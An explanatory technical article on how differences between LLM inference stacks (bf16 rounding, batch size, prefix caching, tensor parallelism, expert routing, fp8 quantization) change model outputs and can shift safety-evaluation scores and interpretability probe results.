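# How differences between inference stacks distort safety evaluations and interpretability results

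## What is an inference stack, and why does one model run on several?

A trained large language model is a fixed collection of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. Inference means using a computer to combine these weights with a prompt and produce an output. The weights do not determine how the computer does the arithmetic, so whoever runs the model has to choose the chips, the format for storing numbers, the kernels (low-level programs for single operations such as matrix multiplication), the engine that schedules requests, and settings such as the sampling temperature. Together these make up the inference stack. Two stacks given the same weights and prompt usually compute slightly different numbers, and sometimes the difference is large enough to change the text.

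This matters for AI safety because researchers often test a model on one stack while a company serves it to users on another. An evaluation might find that a model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, or an interpretability study might find an internal signal that correlates with deception. Whether either result holds on the stack that serves users depends on how much the two stacks differ and how sensitive the result is to small numerical changes.

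### One request, from prompt to output

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question. The software wraps the question in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, and a tokenizer cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector. For the token at position $j$,

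$$x_{\ell+1,j} = x_{\ell,j} + f_\ell(x_{\ell,1},\dots,x_{\ell,j}),$$

where $f_\ell$ is the computation of layer $\ell$, which draws on the current token and all earlier ones. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the residual-stream activations. Since every layer builds on the sum so far, an error from an early layer travels on to all the later ones.

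After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a large matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. The engine then picks a token. Under greedy decoding (temperature zero) it always takes the one with the highest logit. Otherwise it draws at random from the probabilities, often after it has cut off the unlikely tail. For the Claude models, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a cut that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a cumulative probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999.

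The engine appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. It processes the prompt in a phase called prefill, then generates new tokens one at a time in a phase called decode. In each layer, the computation for a new token uses two vectors from each earlier token, a key and a value. The engine stores these vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step, so an error in a stored key or value can affect every later token in the response.

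A tiny change in the logits usually doesn't affect a greedy choice, because the top token leads by a wide margin. But in a near-tie, the two highest logits are so close that rounding can swap them. The newly chosen token then becomes part of the input to every later step, so two responses to the same prompt can differ from that point on.

### Number formats

Computers store most of these quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. The exponent bits set the range, or how large or small a value can be, while the mantissa bits set the precision, or how close together two distinct values can be. Three formats are especially common.

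| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Next value above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.00000012 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | about 6.6 × 10⁴ | about 1.000977 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.007812 |

The gaps between neighbouring floating-point values widen as the values grow. Between 16 and 32, bf16 values are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 20.05 both round to 20 and the engine has to break the tie. In fp16 the two logits stay distinct.

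Google introduced bf16 because its wide range protects training from overflow, and it became the usual format for training large models (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*). Its low precision does not seem to make a model worse on average. When Qi, Liu and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, with 32 responses to each problem, it scored 50.4% in bf16, 50.6% in fp16 and 51.5% in fp32. Individual answers can still change when the average is steady, and they may matter more in a safety evaluation than the average does.

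A format's name does not fully describe the arithmetic either. Two engines can both load a model "in fp16" but round at different points. Some engines multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in fp32, while others may round to 16 bits along the way.

### Research stacks and serving stacks

A typical research stack is set up mainly for inspecting the model. The researcher loads 16-bit weights into an open library such as Hugging Face's transformers and runs one prompt, or a small fixed batch, at a time. Hooks, small functions that run during the model's computation, copy or edit its activations. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compares engines against a reference setup of this sort, which used transformers with fp16 weights, greedy decoding and a batch size of one on a single NVIDIA H100 chip.

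A serving stack has to answer many people quickly and cheaply, and nearly every technique for doing so changes the computation:

- Batching means computing several users' requests together. On a busy service the batch changes from moment to moment as requests arrive and finish.
- Prefix caching reuses the stored keys and values of a passage, such as a long system prompt, that many requests have in common.
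- Sharding splits a model over several chips. In tensor parallelism, a common form, each chip holds part of every layer's matrices and the chips add up their partial results.
- Quantization stores weights, activations or the KV cache in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, with a scale that maps them back to real values.
- A fused kernel performs several operations in one pass. It may never write the intermediate values to memory, in which case a hook has nothing to copy.

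Serving engines can be much faster than research libraries. Pape and colleagues measured the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3 30B at about 12 tokens per second in transformers and about 137 in SGLang, an open-source serving engine. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, at 76 tokens per second in transformers and 109 in SGLang. Companies therefore have little reason to serve a large model from a research library, and many researchers have moved to serving engines too.

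As a result, "research stack" describes a role more than specific software, and readers of a paper often cannot tell which software was used. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and services in January 2026 and identified 9,018 papers at leading machine-learning conferences that used locally run open-weight models. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36% named the engine.

Large developers also run the same model on different makes of chip. Anthropic, the best-documented case, wrote in September 2025 that it served Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and that its models were too large for a single chip and ran across "tens of chips or more". Each platform needs its own optimizations. Anthropic said it held them to "strict equivalence standards", aiming for the same quality of response whichever platform handles a request. Equal quality doesn't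 require identical numerical results, so two platforms could achieve it and still answer the same borderline prompt differently.

When Anthropic (2026) announced an order for more TPU capacity, it said that using a variety of chips lets it match workloads to the chips best suited to them and gives customers a more resilient service. By October 2026 it had added AMD's GPUs as a fourth chip family, according to Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google*. The article quotes a public filing in which Anthropic says that it manages its computing capacity as a "single, fungible pool", with software that directs work to the chips where it is most productive.

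Adding a platform has been slow because engineers had to write and tune kernels for the new chip, but that may be changing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports Anthropic's claim that one of its models wrote almost all of the kernels for an AMD chip and cut the work from as much as 12 months to about three days. If that claim holds more generally, developers will probably run each model on more stacks, and each new set of kernels can introduce numerical differences.

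### What a difference can disturb

Most safety evaluations measure a rate. The evaluator sends the model $N$ prompts, and a person or a second model grades each response, for instance as a refusal (1) or not (0). The refusal rate is the sum of the grades divided by $N$. Attack success rate is calculated the same way, but counts the adversarial prompts that got a harmful answer. Numerical differences inside the model affect these rates only if they change the text of a response in a way that changes its grade. A flip is a change in an item's grade between two stacks. On a set of 200 prompts, one flip moves the rate by half a percentage point, unless a flip in the opposite direction cancels it. The total change can be larger. On JailbreakBench, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, Pape and colleagues found that the attack success rate of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by 8.9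 percentage points across engines.

Interpretability tools work on the activations directly. An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest version takes the activation $x_j$ of each of the $n$ tokens in a prompt at one layer near the middle of the model, multiplies it by a learned vector $w$, and averages:

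$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j .$$

The probe adds a constant to $s$ and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If that number exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system can step in before the model continues its answer. Google DeepMind has put probes like this into the public versions of Gemini. They take little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes to answer. A deployed probe therefore has to work with whatever activations the serving stack produces, even if its developers trained it on activations from elsewhere.

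A sparse autoencoder (SAE) decomposes an activation vector into a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once. In a common design it computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then rebuilds an approximation of $x$ from the features in $h$ that remain. Researchers try to attach a meaning to each feature, such as "text about weapons" or "the user is upset". A feature whose value sits just above zero can drop out after a small change in $x$, and one just below can appear.

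Almost any numerical difference between stacks slightly changes a probe's score or an SAE's feature values, but the probe's classification changes only if its score crosses the threshold. An evaluation score can change only if the numerical difference changes a token, after which the rest of the response may also differ. A probe that runs on the model's own output is affected in both ways, because after a token changes it is scoring different text.

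### Three kinds of difference

Rounding can make mathematically equal computations give different results. For example, suppose 1, 0.003 and 0.003 are added in bf16, with rounding after each step. Adding from left to right gives 1, because each small number is less than half the gap between 1 and the next bf16 value, so the sum rounds back to 1 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078, because their sum is more than half that gap. Stacks add long lists of numbers in different orders, and even within one stack the order can depend on how many other requests share the batch.

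Reinforcement learning makes these differences easy to measure, because training systems commonly generate text with one engine and then recompute its probabilities with another. Qi and colleagues call such pairs of engines "mathematically identical" but numerically different. *Relax* (2026), a paper on one such system, reports that for the model Qwen3-4B the two engines' log-probabilities for a token differed by 0.0122 in bf16, a change of roughly 1.2% in the token's probability. In fp16 the difference was 0.0016, about 7.7 times smaller. Because fp16 has three more mantissa bits than bf16, it is eight times finer, so the result is close to what we would expect if rounding caused nearly all of the gap.

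An operator who quantizes weights from 16 bits to 4 knowingly accepts a larger error to save memory and increase speed. The error in a quantized weight is the same for every request, unlike rounding error that changes with the batch, so it can push a model's behaviour consistently in one direction. Anthropic similarly used an approximate algorithm on its TPUs to find the most probable tokens quickly, and accepted possible inaccuracies among the least probable ones.

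Bugs make a stack compute something its operators did not intend. In 2025, for example, that same approximate search sometimes dropped the most probable token. An engineer can tell roughly how large a single rounding error can be from the number format, but there is no comparable limit on the error a bug can cause.

Hidden defaults are harder to classify, since the engine's developers chose them on purpose. For an evaluator they act like bugs, because the stack runs a procedure the evaluator did not specify. Pape and colleagues traced their largest score gaps to such defaults. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular engine for running models locally. Ollama applied a penalty on repeated words, and turning it off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra start marker to the prompt,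 and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. After they aligned such settings, numerical differences between engines remained, but no single optimization consistently raised or lowered scores.

Retraining a model, rewriting its system prompt or changing the evaluation harness (the program that sends the prompts and grades the answers) does not count as a difference between stacks. These changes can also alter a result, but they change what the stack has to compute or how the harness grades the answers. Quantization does count, even though it alters the stored weights, because it re-encodes what the model has already learned and usually involves no new training.

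## Why do batching, caching and sharding change the numbers?

Batching, caching and sharding all change the order in which chips add long lists of numbers and the points at which they round the totals. The order matters because floating-point addition is not associative, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$.

### Three numbers, two totals

Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bf16 values are 2 apart, so the format cannot represent 257. That number lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for such ties rounds it to 256. Suppose a chip has to add 256, 1 and 1, and rounds to bf16 after each step. The result depends on which pair it adds first:

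$$(256+1)+1 \;\rightarrow\; 256+1 \;\rightarrow\; 256$$

$$256+(1+1) \;\rightarrow\; 256+2 \;\rightarrow\; 258$$

Most kernels avoid errors this large. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains that kernels for matrix multiplication and attention commonly keep the running total in fp32. In fp32 both orders give 258. But in longer sums fp32 totals also depend slightly on the order, and the kernel usually rounds the finished total to bf16 before the next operation uses it. Usually both totals round to the same value and the difference disappears. However, if one order gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the first total rounds to 256 and the second to 258, so a gap of 0.00006 becomes a gap of 2. A model computes so many sums for each token that a few will land near a halfway point like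 this, and the later layers then start from slightly different inputs.

Kernels also differ in where they round. A textbook implementation of attention rounds its table of scores to 16 bits before using it, while a fused kernel can keep the scores in higher precision. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that two such implementations agreed to within 0.0001 on every logit in fp32, but that in bf16 the largest difference between their logits averaged 2.08. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that different chips also round intermediate results differently.

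### Thread timing or batch size?

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. If each thread added its share to a common total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on timing, and the same computation could give a different result on each run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of why reasoning models give irreproducible answers, describes the order of summation as "determined by thread scheduling", and many engineers have offered similar explanations.

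In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab quoted that paper and argued that the explanation misses the main cause. His post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, starts with a test that multiplies the same two bf16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. The results are identical to the last bit. Thread timing matters only if a kernel uses atomic adds, which let threads update a shared total in whatever order they arrive. Computing a language model's output typically involves no atomic adds. Engineers can usually avoid them by giving each whole sum to one core, or by splitting the sum and combining the pieces in a set order.

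Batch size can vary, and kernel libraries contain several ways of doing the same operation and use whichever is fastest for the size of the job. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, although each version gave exactly the same result every time it ran. The example exaggerates the effect because its large positive and negative products nearly cancel, which exposes the rounding error.

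A server can therefore be deterministic while its users see varying outputs. If it received the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. But no user controls the other requests, and their number determines the batch size, which determines the order of addition. A prompt can get one answer on a quiet server and another on a busy one, even though no information passes between users' requests. The same applies to CPUs and TPUs.

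*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) includes a small check on Qwen3-4B that supports this diagnosis. Repeating a run in batches of eight reproduced the scores of the answer options exactly on 11 questions. On 225 questions, switching from one sequence at a time to batches of eight moved the scores by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75.

Thread timing does affect results in some cases. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, attributes nondeterminism in training largely to atomic adds in some training kernels. Zhang and colleagues also list some split sums, and some operations that add results across GPUs, as sources of run-to-run variation. An engineer can check a particular stack by submitting the same batch many times. Batch size cannot explain any variation between those runs, but it is probably the cause if results vary only when the batch changes.

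### How a kernel can keep a fixed order

*CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on the size of the batch, the other requests in it or the request's position among them. This is stricter than requiring the same result each time the same batch is run. Operations that treat each number separately usually meet the definition already. Thinking Machines Lab identified normalization, matrix multiplication and attention as the operations that need work to meet it, because they compute sums.

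Normalization rescales a token's vector so that its entries keep a similar overall size. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

$$y_i = \frac{g_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $g_i$ is a learned weight. When a batch contains many tokens, each core of the chip can sum the squares for one token from start to finish. With only a few tokens most cores would sit idle, so a fast kernel splits each vector among several cores and then adds their partial sums. That changes the order. A batch-invariant kernel keeps each vector on one core and accepts the idle ones. It could also split every vector the same way at every batch size.

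In matrix multiplication, every number in the output is the sum of many products. Kernels usually divide the output into rectangular tiles and have one core compute all the sums in a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which is too few to keep a large GPU busy. A kernel may then use split-K, which divides each sum among cores. For small batches it may also use a different chip instruction, with its own order of addition. Batch-invariant kernels avoid these changes by using one configuration for every batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the loss of split-K as one reason they run more slowly.

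Attention is the hardest case because its sums run over the earlier tokens of the text. For each new token, an attention head computes

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the stored value vector of token $j$ and $a_j$ is the weight that the new token places on it. During decode each request contributes only one new token, which gives the cores little to share out. Engines therefore divide the cached tokens among cores, a method known as split-KV. If the engine sets the number of pieces by how much spare capacity the GPU has, it might process 1,000 cached tokens in one piece when the batch is large and in four pieces of 250 when it is small.

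Thinking Machines Lab solves this by fixing the size of the pieces rather than their number. With a size of 256, the engine divides 1,000 tokens into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232, however many requests it is handling, so it adds the same pieces in the same order for any given token. If it always used four pieces instead, the cuts would move with the amount of text in each pass.

Engineers can use different kernels for different batches, as long as the kernels accumulate in the same order. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek wrote two kernels for the attention step of decoding and designed the second to accumulate in the same order as the first. *CoRun* instead pads batches to a fixed shape, so that ordinary kernels always process the same size of job. Even then, a request's position in the batch can affect split-KV attention, so *CoRun* switches split-KV off during decode.

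### A thousand completions of one prompt

To test how much the missing invariance matters in practice, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times, whereas reproducible decoding would have produced the same text every time.

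All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Replacing the kernels removed all the variation, which is strong evidence about the cause. The test used only one prompt and one model, so it can't show how often texts diverge in general. The number of distinct completions can also change when a test is repeated. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), running one prompt through Qwen3-8B in five batch settings produced two distinct completions, but repeating the whole procedure five times produced only one distinct completion.

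### Why caching and chunking alter the same sums

Even when a server is handling only one request, the engine can process the request's tokens in different groupings. In chunked prefill, the engine cuts a long prompt into pieces so that other users' responses don't have to wait for all of it. Prefix caching lets the engine skip a passage it has already processed. Both techniques change how many tokens go through the model in one pass, and therefore which kernels run. They also change how much of the text is already in the KV cache when attention begins.

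Some attention kernels process cached and new tokens separately, which can shift the boundaries between blocks. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. If the cache holds 80 tokens and the engine is processing 48 more, the cached tokens need three blocks, the last partly empty, and the new tokens need two, for a total of five. Processing all 128 tokens at once would take four. The values are the same in both cases, but the kernel groups them differently. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel runs fixes this, because their layout then never depends on how the engine split the prompt.

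Cached values can also carry earlier rounding into later steps. Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, separated this effect from the kernels' effect. They studied speculative decoding, in which an engine guesses several tokens ahead and then checks all the guesses in one model pass. Using Qwen3-0.6B in bf16, they compared each variant with a reference that generated one token at a time.

| What differed from the reference | Positions where the top token changed, out of 5,253 |
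|---|---|
| Several tokens per pass, reference cache | 40 |
| One token per pass, cache written by multi-token passes | 42 |
| Both | 37 |

A cache written by multi-token passes disturbed the results about as much as the multi-token passes themselves. The two effects were not additive, because the top token changes only if the error happens to cross the narrow gap between the leading tokens. Khan and R also compared passes of different widths. Passes of two and three tokens gave identical logits, as did passes of four, five and six. A one-token pass never matched a wider one exactly. We would expect this pattern if the software switches kernels at certain sizes. The exact groupings probably differ on other systems, since the experiment used one GPU and one set of software.

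Prefix caching can change the numbers for the same two reasons. It changes the size of the passes, and it reuses stored values that an earlier request may have produced in a different batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that turning it on changed the generated text for 30% to 52% of prompts, depending on the model, but the experiments did not isolate which of the two was responsible. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that features of this kind, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic, flip graded answers about as often as reordering the same requests does. These differences are not inherent in caching, because if every kernel used a fixed order of operations, the cached keys and values would match freshly computed ones to the last bit.

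### Dividing one sum between two chips

Batch-invariant kernels don't protect against a change in the number of chips. In the earlier example of adding 256, 1 and 1, one chip that accumulates in fp32 gets exactly 258, which needs no rounding in bf16. If one chip instead holds 256 and 1 and a second chip holds the remaining 1, the first chip's partial sum is 257, which rounds to 256 in bf16. Adding the second chip's 1 gives 257, which again rounds to 256.

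If the first chip had held only the 256, the second would have contributed 2 and the total would have been 258. The result depends on where the split falls and on when the chips round, which also varies between kernels. The error in this example would disappear if the chips exchanged their partial sums in fp32 and rounded only at the end, but they would have to send twice as much data.

Tensor parallelism creates this situation throughout a model. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing a weight matrix. In a column-parallel layer, each chip computes complete sums for its own share of the outputs, so adding more chips leaves each sum intact. In a row-parallel layer, every output is spread over all $C$ chips,

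$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i,$$

where $X_i$ and $W_i$ are the parts of the input and the weight matrix on chip $i$. The chips then have to add their partial results, an operation called all-reduce. In a standard transformer this happens twice per layer, once at the end of attention and once at the end of the feed-forward block. Changing $C$ regroups the sum each time, even if every chip uses batch-invariant kernels. Other forms of sharding are less troublesome. Placing different layers on different chips leaves the sums alone, and running several complete copies of a model only changes the batch size.

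To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems with 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs and three batch sizes, a total of 12 configurations. They sampled with fixed random seeds and allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. With ordinary bf16 kernels, the model gave 12 different responses to each problem in one set, one per configuration. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average number of different responses per problem to 7.87, and the researchers' own kernels reduced it to 1.

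Those kernels add partial results according to a fixed binary tree. With four partial results, for instance, the calculation is always

$$(p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4).$$

A single chip can compute the whole sum. With two chips, one computes $p_1+p_2$, the other computes $p_3+p_4$, and they add the results. The total is the same as long as the intermediate sums keep the same precision.

An operator normally sets the number of chips when starting a server, so it doesn't vary between requests as batch size does. But the numbers still differ between a research stack that runs a model on one GPU and a serving stack that spreads the same model over eight.

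### When rounding selects a different expert

The errors so far have been small adjustments to a sum. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a small error can also change which part of the network runs. Each MoE layer contains many sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the $k$ with the highest scores. Its output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i\,E_i(x),$$

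where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight.

If two experts are almost tied for the last place in the top $k$, rounding can change which one is selected. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for reinforcement learning, gives the example of one engine selecting experts 2 and 7 for a token while another selects 2 and 8. Experts 7 and 8 may have nearly equal scores, but they have different weights and can produce quite different outputs, so a small error in the scores can cause a large change in the computation.

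Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model routes the same token to different experts in different engines, in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). They used Qwen3-30B-A3B to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same text through a training engine. About 10% of the routing decisions differed between the engines, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

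The swaps also accounted for most of the extra disagreement between the engines on the MoE model, compared with a smaller model without experts. Ma and colleagues measured how much the engines' output probabilities differed using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was about 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for the smaller model. When they forced the training engine to use the experts that SGLang had selected, the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports that routing differences explained about 96% of the mismatch in another MoE model.

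Both results compare two engines, so they don't measure how often a change in batch size alone switches an expert. *Inference for Reasoning Models* varied the batch and found that two MoE models produced at least as many distinct completions as a dense model (one without experts). But the models differed in other ways, and the experiment did not record which experts ran. Batching plausibly causes expert swaps on a busy server, but the evidence is indirect.

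### How rounding becomes a different token

Suppose token A leads token B, with logits $z_A > z_B$, and a change of stack adds errors $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ to the two logits. Token B overtakes A only if

$$\delta_B - \delta_A > z_A - z_B.$$

An error that raises both logits equally is harmless. The error in B's favour has to exceed A's lead.

bf16 values are spaced so coarsely that rounding can easily erase or reverse a small difference between two logits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring values are 0.0625 apart. Two such neighbours are 12.4375 and 12.5, and numbers between them round up if they exceed 12.46875. Suppose that before the final rounding token A's logit is 12.48 and token B's is 12.46. A rounds to 12.5 and B to 12.4375, so greedy decoding picks A. If another stack computes B's logit as 12.47, both round to 12.5 and the engine has to break a tie. If that stack also computes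 A's logit as 12.465, which is only 0.015 lower, A rounds to 12.4375 and greedy decoding picks B.

Yuan and colleagues report a case in which a model's most likely next token changed when they ran the same prompt on a different configuration. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, so we can calculate the logit differences from these figures. In the first run, the logit for "know" was 0.125 higher than the logit for "have", which is a single bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32. In the second, the two logits were equal to within the precision of the reported figures.

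Larger samples confirm that texts diverge at near-ties. Khan and R collected 296 points at which a response first departed from the reference. The top token's lead at these points was never above 0.375, compared with a median lead of 3.12 across all tokens. The top two logits were exactly equal at 39% of these points, but at only 1.5% of tokens overall.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found the same pattern when they switched a small model between bf16 and fp16. Of 100 mathematics prompts, 59 produced different texts, and in 30 of those the top two logits were exactly tied in bf16 where the texts split. The error accumulated through the model's 22 layers did not predict at which steps the token changed. Predicting which responses will change therefore requires knowing how often the top two logits are nearly tied, as well as the typical size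 of the rounding error.

Once a token changes, the two stacks are continuing different texts. Their logits can then differ by whole units rather than by rounding error, and their KV caches store different keys and values at that position. In the Feynman test, a model that has written "Queens" may phrase the next sentence differently from one that has written "New York City". Each branch can split again at later near-ties, which is how one early fork could grow into 80 texts. Of the 59 diverging pairs that Du and colleagues examined, 24 differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens.

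The problem also occurs with random sampling. Even with a fixed seed, a slight shift in the probabilities can change which token is chosen if the random number falls near the boundary between two tokens.

Longer responses offer more opportunities for a split. If each token had an independent chance of one in 1,000 of changing, the probability of at least one change in a response of $n$ tokens would be

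$$1-(1-0.001)^n.$$

If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change would be about 10% in a response of 100 tokens and 63% in one of 1,000. For a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers, at least one change would be almost certain.

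## How often does rounding change what a model answers?

A changed token often doesn't change the answer. If one run of a model writes "so" where another writes "therefore", both will usually reach the same number at the end of a calculation, but sometimes a small change in wording is followed by a different answer. In *Exact on Paper*, the independent researcher Sharven Rane describes a GSM8K word problem that a small model answered correctly, with 26, in three separate runs. With prefix caching turned on, the model wrote the same text for the first 46% of its characters, then added one word while restating a sentence, and answered 13.

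How often rounding changes a model's answer depends on what counts as a change. Rounding can change the text of a response but not the answer, or the answer but not the grade, as when one wrong number replaces another. Even when many grades flip, the overall score can stay the same because flips in opposite directions cancel.

### Running the same server twice

Rane measured texts, answers and grades on the same set of runs. The runs used Qwen3 4B Instruct in bf16 with greedy decoding, on one consumer GPU with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. The 3,380 items came from five benchmarks: two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH500), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and two sets of short programming tasks. A program graded every response, and regrading the same responses gave the same grades, so any flip in a grade had to come from the text.

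Rane first ran one unchanged configuration three times, restarting the server each time, and then twice more with the requests in a different order. These runs give two noise floors, which are the flip rates between repeated runs of an unchanged configuration.

| Compared with the original runs | Different text | Different answer | Different grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted server, same order | 24.56% | 3.01% | 1.38% |
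| Same requests, new order | 29.00% | 3.57% | 1.72% |

About one in 18 of the changed texts also received a different grade. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so Rane attributes the differences to numerical causes, such as which requests shared a batch and which kernels the engine chose. Reordering the requests changes the batches more than a restart does, which would explain why reordering has a higher floor.

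### Do caching and speculative decoding add more flips?

Rane then changed one serving feature at a time. Seven of the changes would have no effect on greedy decoding in exact arithmetic, so Rane calls these features exact. They were:

- turning on prefix caching
- splitting long prompts into chunks of 512 tokens
- limiting the server to 16 requests at once
- turning off CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine replays to save time
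- three versions of speculative decoding

Each of the seven flipped between 1.47% and 1.78% of grades. Accuracy was 85.9% in the reference runs and changed by at most 0.42 percentage points.

Before the main runs, Rane wrote down a rule that a feature would count as changing answers if the lower confidence bound on its flip rate exceeded the restart floor. Three of the seven features met this rule, but so did both reordered runs, in which no setting had changed. No feature stood out against the reordering floor. The largest estimated excess over it was 0.06 points, although the data can't rule out an excess of about 0.3 points. For this model, turning on prefix caching changes answers about as often as receiving the same requests in a different order, which happens constantly on a busy server.

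Batch-invariant kernels, which fix how sums are grouped, provide a more direct test. If these features change answers only by changing that grouping, the flips should disappear with these kernels. When Rane repeated the whole experiment with them, every restart, every reordering and all seven features produced the same tokens on all 3,380 items.

Storing either the KV cache or the weights in fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format, still flipped grades with batch-invariant kernels. The fp8 cache flipped 3.36% of grades with ordinary kernels and 3.91% with batch-invariant ones. The noise floor with batch-invariant kernels is zero, so we can attribute all of the 3.91%, or 132 items, to the lower precision.

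A benchmark score would not have shown this because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. With ordinary kernels, the fp8 cache turned 61 right answers wrong and 63 wrong answers right compared with one of the reference runs, a net gain of two. It also affected questions that rounding noise rarely affected. The exact features flipped at most 0.41% of the MMLU grades, while the fp8 cache flipped 2.63%.

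The experiment covered one small model, one version of vLLM and one GPU, with a single run per feature. Rane expects the noise floor to be higher in production, where requests also arrive at irregular times.

### A gate that rejected an unchanged server

Rane built a gate that automates this comparison and blocks any change that flips too many grades. It subtracts the noise floor from the new configuration's flip rate to get the excess. The configuration passes if the upper confidence bound on the excess is at most 0.5 percentage points, fails if the lower bound is above 0.5, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. A second test checks that accuracy has stayed within one point.

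Rane tested the gate for false alarms by treating each of the three restarts as a new configuration and comparing it with the other two. The first and third passed, but the second failed even though nothing about the server had changed.

The problem was the floor, which was too low because it came from a single pair of runs. Disagreement varied a lot between pairs. The first and third runs disagreed on 25 grades, while the first and second disagreed on 62. When the second run stood in for the new configuration, only the first and third were left to set the floor, and they happened to be the pair that agreed most. That put the floor at 0.74%. The second run disagreed with the other two on about 1.7% of items, which is ordinary for this server but almost one percentage point above the floor.

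The confidence intervals didn't prevent the mistake because Rane computed them by resampling the test items. This estimates how much the result depends on the choice of questions, but not how much the floor would change with a different pair of runs. Rane therefore recommends at least three reference runs, including some with the requests reordered.

With ordinary kernels, the gate was also inconclusive for five of the seven exact features, which are harmless changes, because even 3,380 items were too few to show that the features' excess was below half a point. With batch-invariant kernels, it passed every unchanged server and every exact feature, and it failed both fp8 configurations.

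### Longer responses flip more often

In *Exact on Paper*, the exact features flipped 4.5% to 6.5% of grades on MATH500, where the model could write up to 4,096 tokens. That was at least ten times the rate on MMLU. Rane checked how well flips could be predicted from how narrow the top token's lead tended to get during a response and, separately, from the response's length. Given one item that flipped and one that didn't, Rane could pick out the flipped one 89% of the time using the narrow leads and 88% of the time using length. Long responses contain more near-ties, so it's hard to separate the two predictors.

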